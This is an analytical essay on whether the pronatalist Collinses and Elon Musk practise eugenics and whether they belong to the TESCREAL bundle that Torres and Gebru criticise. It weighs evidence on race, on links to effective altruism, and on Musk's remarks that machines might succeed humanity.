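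That is a reasonable explanation of the word "target", and "unfortunately" supports it. But it doesn't account for his remark on the same call that the couple worked hard to spread ideas within a narrow network of influential people "because they are also the people we want having kids". This is the best evidence that the Collinses practise selective encouragement. It doesn't show that they want anyone else to have fewer children, and HOPE not hate goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that they care less about everyone having more babies than about "elites" doing so.

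The investigation also produced evidence in their favour. Malcolm Collins told the reporter, whom he had no reason to think hostile, that he would never persuade the general population to fix its declining IQ, and added, "I don't think that there's an ethical way that you can." People who secretly favoured coercion would be more likely to say so in that conversation than on television. In public, the couple say they are trying to prevent coercion. Human Life Review's *Be Fruitful and Engineer* repeats Malcolm's warning to the Guardian that, unless the population grows, only cultures that give women no choice will survive. Simone Collins told NPR, according to Michigan Public (2025), that they wanted to show their culture values children and to take "a regulatory foot off the neck of parents". She also said that they "constantly court controversy" because it gets clicks, so it is hard to know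 how literally to take their more outrageous remarks.

Others have used the word "eugenics" less carefully. Lillian Tara, whom the Collinses introduced as chief executive of Pronatalist.org, described her work with them as eugenics three times during a call with the reporter. Malcolm Collins says she has since left, but her remarks show how one colleague saw the work. Edward Dutton, whom HOPE not hate describes as a pseudo-scientific racist, introduced Simone on his podcast as involved in "basically eugenics", and she didn't object. Her silence is weak evidence that she agreed, and Malcolm said there was no point in arguing with every accusation.

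### Race and the far right

Much of *Breed or Die* is about whom the Collinses know. In 2023 they spoke at a conference in Austin organised by Kevin Dolan, an activist in a far-right Mormon movement, and the white nationalist Jared Taylor was in the audience. Malcolm Collins said he hadn't known Taylor was coming, that the couple never turn down a chance to speak, and that nobody can talk racists out of their positions without exposing them to other ideas. The Collinses also interviewed Dutton and recommended a book in which he writes that black children do worse at school for genetic reasons. Malcolm told HOPE not hate that they hadn't known about the passage and regretted promoting the book.

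HOPE not hate calls the couple "allies of an extremist cause", but its evidence is mostly of contact with racists, which doesn't prove that the Collinses are racist themselves. One of their own episodes is titled "Scientific Racism is for Midwits (as is Ethno-Nationalism)". But their later behaviour weakens the apology. After the investigation they made an episode, *Are Progressives Mutants Who Hate Society?*, about Dutton's theory that harmful mutations have produced people who sabotage everyone else's chances of having children. The show notes thank Dutton and list "active eugenics in communities" among the "brutal choices ahead", along with embryo selection, germline editing and slow dysgenic collapse. Listing a choice isn't recommending it, but a community that pressured its members over their genetic choices would be practising eugenics even by Malcolm Collins's definition.

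The Collinses' direct claims about race are more limited. In *What Really Happened Before the Viral Interview*, Collins and Collins (2025) complain that a television journalist denied any genetic differences between black and white people, even in skin colour. According to Human Life Review, the dispute was about Malcolm's claim that genetic differences between black women and others affect pregnancy and fertility. Even if false, this claim does not imply that one race is better than another, and it is not about intelligence.

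Their writing on culture is also hard to reconcile with white nationalism. *Demographic Collapse* proposes an "endangered list" of peoples with very low birth rates, which begins with Koreans, Japanese, Jains and Parsis and ends with Italians. They say that a future in which only their own descendants carried on their values would be "far from optimal". BioEdge (2025) quotes Pronatalist.org as listing tolerance for diversity among the things that a falling population threatens. Population Balance, summarising its interview with Torres, says that the couple are repopulating humanity with "their own seemingly superior genetic material". They do hope to have a great many descendants, but they have also asked other peoples to do the same.

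The Bulwark's *Meet the Weirdos Making Pronatalism Look Like Racist Insanity* quotes other pronatalists, including a matchmaking entrepreneur whose goal is "more, better people" and a speaker who won loud applause for attacking the Civil Rights Act. The Collinses share platforms with such people, but they are responsible only for their own views.

### Does ancestry matter?

In the DAIR Institute's summary of their paper, Torres and Gebru argue that the thinking behind the race to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, and that "as a result" the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread. Effective altruists have mostly rejected the idea that transhumanism is eugenics. *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*, another EA Forum post, calls it a "farcical claim", though it concedes that enhancement could increase disparities in health and happiness.

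An idea's origin doesn't determine what it means now. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how genetics and eugenics developed together and remained associated through the 1940s and beyond, while individual geneticists supported the movement, opposed it or kept out of it. Nobody concludes from this that today's geneticists are eugenicists. Transhumanism's descent from eugenics is also open to question, since *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page on Huxley's use of the word, traces the modern movement to Max More and the Extropy Institute.

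Torres's argument that eugenic attitudes have persisted is better than their argument from ancestry, because it concerns what people think now. They point out that Sandberg has cited *The Bell Curve* on IQ and poverty, and that Yudkowsky once answered a request to design a eugenics programme with a ten-part recipe, although Torres accepts that this was a fictional exercise. In *A Short History of Eugenics*, they add that every new version of eugenics has come with a promise that it would not be like the last. That history is a good reason to check such promises rather than trust them.

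But the evidence has to be checked separately for each person. Torres says that not every effective altruist or longtermist holds these views, and the series uses Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and others as examples. Sandberg's reading habits can't show what Simone Collins believes. That requires her own statements and her husband's, and HOPE not hate, which has no theory about transhumanism, did more than Torres to collect them.

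### A hard case

Suppose a couple have five embryos and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. They also urge everyone, rich and poor and of every ethnic group, to have more children. They coerce nobody, don't favour the "fit", and have no opinions about race. Choosing the embryo was liberal eugenics, but their campaign isn't eugenic, because it would leave each group's share of the population about the same.

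Torres would say that this is too lenient, since the primer claims that the old and new eugenics are "not so different in practice". This has some merit. If most parents selected for intelligence, the population would change much as it might under a government programme, and parents who refused might come under pressure to conform. But that is an objection to widespread selection, which one couple's choice does little to bring about. It also has nothing to do with birth rates, since someone who wanted the world's population to halve could select embryos in the same way.

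The Collinses closely resemble this couple and often sound like them in interviews. Unlike the couple, they fear that the wrong people are having most of the children, and they have said privately which people they want to have more. That would be positive eugenics of the kind Galton proposed even if they had never used IVF. The same would be true of Musk if his former associate described him accurately.

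## Do pronatalists and effective altruists belong to one movement?

Pronatalism is not one of the seven ideologies that Torres and Gebru group together as TESCREAL. The two group these ideologies mainly because they trace them all to twentieth-century eugenics and see in all of them the hope of a utopia built with artificial general intelligence (AGI). DAIR, Gebru's research institute, presents their paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why companies are trying so hard to build AGI.

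Pronatalism's lack of a letter in "TESCREAL" is only weak evidence that pronatalists are outside the movement. Effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, has no letter either, yet Torres thinks its vision of the future and effective altruism's are "more or less identical". If accelerationists can belong without a letter, pronatalists such as Musk and the Collinses could too.

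Four kinds of evidence might show that pronatalists and effective altruists belong to one movement: shared ancestry, shared people and money, shared goals, and what people call themselves. Ancestry is the weakest, even if transhumanism does descend from Huxley's eugenics, because movements often grow out of others that they then oppose, as Lutheranism grew out of the Catholic Church. Friendships and donations are better evidence, though people also befriend and fund outsiders. A shared goal matters only if it is distinctive, since nearly everyone wants civilisation to survive. What people call themselves is usually the best guide, but a movement may not accept everyone who claims to belong.

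### The Collinses' faction

In a text message to Business Insider on 12 November 2022, Simone Collins described "our faction" as "more conservative, pronatalist, long-termist-civilization-building-focused, likely to self fund". She thought that with FTX gone, it was "100X more likely to become a real, dominant faction in the EA space".

The Collinses' reference to their faction of effective altruism is good evidence that they then saw themselves as part of the movement, and as longtermists of some kind. But the message also shows their distance from other effective altruists. They were more conservative, they didn't expect to need the movement's donors, and their faction was not yet a "real" one.

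If Torres remembers correctly, Tallinn and others donated to the couple's organisation, so it received some longtermist money. That would be a closer tie than acquaintance, but a donor can back a project without sharing its founders' philosophy.

The Collinses' goals partly overlap with longtermism. In the same Business Insider article, Malcolm Collins asked how to create lasting cultures that would lead to a "diverse, thriving, innovative interplanetary empire" that a single asteroid or disease could not destroy. Worry about asteroids and disease is standard in existential-risk reasoning, but the interest in which cultures last is the couple's own and dominates their later publicity. Clearer Thinking's *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (2023), a podcast interview, introduces them as "driving the pronatalist movement" and lists questions about demography, religion and durable cultures, but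 none about effective altruism or AI. Business Insider reported that they identify as secular Calvinists. The word "rationalist" comes from Torres's podcast, Dystopia Now, whose notes call them "rationalist pro-natalism advocates".

Some effective altruists were alarmed by the article. One shared it on the EA Forum, saying they wanted "nothing to do with a faction of people focused on genetic improvement" and on birth rates in "Western Civilization". The poster asked whether MacAskill, or the movement generally, could clearly dissociate from such people. The post attracted so many downvotes that the poster added a note about them.

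The downvotes are weak evidence of sympathy for the Collinses. Some readers may have agreed with the poster, who admitted in the same note that the article "isn't great" and probably wasn't worth most people's time. Others may have disliked the idea of disowning people over one text message.

One commenter strongly endorsed pronatalism and wanted to reduce existential risk to keep their own family safe, but rejected the Collinses' version when the poster went through it point by point. Low birth rates in rich Western countries didn't frighten the commenter, who expected birth rates in China and India to fall too as those countries developed. The commenter first denied that genes had much to do with progressive politics and later withdrew this, but still didn't share the couple's fear that progressive values would die out. The commenter thought that parents might come to care more about the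 future, but that encouraging people to have children was not a particularly effective way to promote longtermism.

These few comments show that someone could be a pronatalist in effective altruist circles without joining Simone Collins's faction, though they can't show what most effective altruists think. One effective altruist also estimated the cost of the faction's cause, and the result was unfavorable.

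### Musk and the longtermists

Musk's connections are much closer. He has donated to longtermist institutes, and messages that came out in his legal fight with Twitter show that he corresponded with MacAskill, who offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. He also called *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy", which is more direct evidence of his views than his donations are. Mother Jones cites a New York Times report that he had been "spending time" with the Collinses.

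So it is fair to call Musk a sympathiser with longtermism, but that doesn't mean his pronatalism comes from it. A person can belong to two movements without having joined one because of the other.

Musk explained himself in a Tablet magazine interview of 1 December 2026, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He wants to maximise the future "light cone" of human consciousness, meaning all the space and time it could ever reach, because he thinks consciousness must either expand or shrink until it dies out. He took the idea from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer works out that the answer to everything is 42 and nobody knows what the question was. Musk reasons that a larger consciousness could ask better questions.

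Musk's goal is very similar to Bostrom's, and distinctive enough to count as evidence for Torres's argument. But their reasons differ: Bostrom counts the lives that would be lost through delay, while Musk wants to understand the universe.

### Shared assumptions and shared beliefs

Brennan, whose *Asterisk* essay is mostly hostile to Torres, agrees that the people Torres groups together have something in common. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because nobody knows how to build a superhuman AI that won't wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks that anyone who delays AI is to blame for the deaths it could have prevented. Brennan points out that both still assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly,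 a medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would notice how much they agreed on, such as elections and equal laws.

The comparison also shows a problem with calling such people a movement. Republicans and Democrats both believe in liberal democracy, but nobody holds one party responsible for the other's tax policy. Brennan complains that Torres rarely separates the assumptions behind a debate from the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist, for instance, can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Globaia, which published a simplified digest of the paper by Gebru and Torres, similarly cautions that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

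Critics also say that Torres mistakes one techno-utopian strand of longtermism for the whole. Torres sometimes invites this criticism. Torres (2026) writes in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* that longtermism "is just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism", with utilitarianism as its foundation. That describes Bostrom's view reasonably well, but it leaves out anyone who accepts longtermism in order to prevent a lasting tyranny, as well as Torres, who once claimed to be a different sort of longtermist.

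Brennan is less convincing in arguing that Torres's real objection is to technological progress. The essay quotes earlier writing in which Torres wanted to slow or halt innovation and called for "lower birthrates, not higher". This shows that Torres is not neutral about birth rates. But Torres could be wrong about all these policies and still be right that pronatalists and effective altruists belong to one movement.

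### Religious pronatalists

Many pronatalists share none of the assumptions on Brennan's list. NPR reported in April 2025 that pronatalist camps disagreed about IVF, genetic engineering and the rehabilitation of eugenics. Most agreed that modern culture undervalues the nuclear family and having lots of babies, and many of them had met the month before at a conference in Austin.

Some religious conservatives regard Musk as an opponent. An article in Public Discourse, a conservative journal, accuses him of "detached posthuman nihilism", which it contrasts with "authentic natalism". It objects that pursuing "more and better babies" takes away the intrinsic meaning of having a family. This objection applies to the reasons for having children, not only to IVF. If a child is good in itself, then producing MacAskill's future researchers or Musk's future Martians is the wrong reason to have one,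 even if their calculations are right.

Students for Life (2023), an American anti-abortion group, was friendlier, introducing pronatalists to its readers as people who had "figured out" that having children is good for the future. It quoted Musk's warning that civilisation might end "in adult diapers" and objected only to his crassness.

This friendliness is a problem for Torres's broader definition of a TESCREAList, which covers anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. An anti-abortion campaigner who speaks at a conference with the Collinses is linked through them to transhumanism and effective altruism, but nobody would call that campaigner a transhumanist. The techno-futurist pronatalists may belong to the TESCREAL bundle, but pronatalism as a whole does not.

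### Torres's newer account

In 2025 and 2026 Torres centred the argument on the bundle's goal. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for some time over whether the human race should survive. Thiel eventually answered "Yes", but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres contrasts this with twentieth-century eugenicists, who were concerned with particular groups within the human species.

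In October 2026, Torres redefined TESCREAL as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview", and a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts it. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) writes that most TESCREALists want posthumans to take over from our biological species, and want those posthumans to be "extensions of us", such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. AI successionists would instead let wholly separate machines take our place. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist.

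This definition is better than the ones from 2023 because it depends on what a person wants rather than whom they know. It also answers one of Brennan's points, that many people who work in tech have never heard of the seven ideologies, since someone can hold a worldview without having a name for it. Torres applies the label to a time before it existed, claiming in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) to have been an active member of "the TESCREAL movement" from 2009 to 2019.

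But the new definition requires evidence about what people want, and Torres often has to infer it. Torres says many TESCREALists favour replacement explicitly and some only "implicitly". They accept that someone could want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, and call this the coexistence view. But they argue that coexistence is totally implausible, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans could use for other things.

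That may be true, but it isn't certain. People keep nature reserves for animals that are of no use to them, and posthumans who had once been human might well be fond of their human relatives. In any case, hoping for coexistence and misjudging its odds is not the same as wishing for extinction.

The Collinses are hard to place under this definition. They select embryos, which is a small step towards enhancement, but Malcolm Collins envisioned an interplanetary empire as an achievement of "our species".

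### Why campaign for babies if machines will take over?

Musk seems to fit the new definition better, which raises the question of why someone who is content for machines to inherit the universe would care how many babies are born in Singapore. On 28 August, AsiaOne's *Elon Musk weighs in again after warning Singapore was 'going extinct'* (2026) reported his comment on the country's fertility rate of 0.87: "Humans are disappearing." On 5 October, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

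A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Musk had already used the image in a tweet of August 2014, quoted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, in which he hoped that "we're not just the biological boot loader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the new post as a recasting of that warning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, as Torres had long warned. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reports that many people read the post the same way.

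The post doesn't quite say that. It describes what would count as success for a bootloader, which stays on the disk after the computer has started. Musk told Tablet that humans should not bow out. He said machines might one day have millions of times as much intelligence as all living things, but nobody knows how robust they will be, so people should remain as a last safeguard. He prefers the future in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where benevolent AIs help humans to multiply and be happy. He also recalled quarrelling with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who called him a speciesist for wanting to make sure that humans still existed.

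On this evidence Musk holds the coexistence view, although he doesn't expect humans to be in charge. In October he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that people could not keep control of machines so much cleverer than themselves, and compared our likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve (Huxiu also published the interview in translation). Torres would answer that such an arrangement won't last. But if Musk believes it will, he can consistently want both superintelligence and more babies.

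Even if he does accept replacement, more births might still help bring it about by supplying settlers for Mars, as Torres's Salon columns suggest. Tech Policy Press also links Silicon Valley's pronatalism to its ambitions for AI and for conquering other worlds.

This explanation works only if superintelligence is a long way off, and the people Torres is describing tend to expect it soon. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052. If superintelligence arrives before then, that child will have done no research towards it and built nothing on Mars. The bootloader post weakens the explanation further, because it describes superintelligence going to the stars, and superintelligence doesn't need human settlers.

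Torres's point that posthumans are supposed to be "extensions of us" suggests another explanation. If posthumans will be transformed people, it matters whose descendants are alive to be transformed, and a large family would give the Collinses some of the influence over the future that they want. But their eleven-generation plan makes much more sense if they think people will still be having children in three hundred years than if they expect posthumans to replace humanity in the next few decades.

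In *Pronatalism*, Karpf doubts that Musk's alarm is real and calls it his "fakest". Karpf notes that immigration and automation, both obvious remedies for a shortage of workers, are dismissed without consideration in one pronatalist appeal, and concludes that the worry is about "the wrong kind of people" having babies. That worry might explain why someone would want both more births and more robots, but not why they would want machines to replace humanity, since someone who hopes for that has little reason to care which humans are replaced.

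Musk's own words best fit the view that births are insurance against AI failing. If AI succeeds, a billion more people will add almost nothing to the total of intelligence, and Musk told Tablet that even trillions of humans could not compete with it. If AI fails or proves fragile, humans will have to carry on by themselves, and he would like there to be plenty of them. Someone could reason this way and still think that AI replacing humans would be a disaster.
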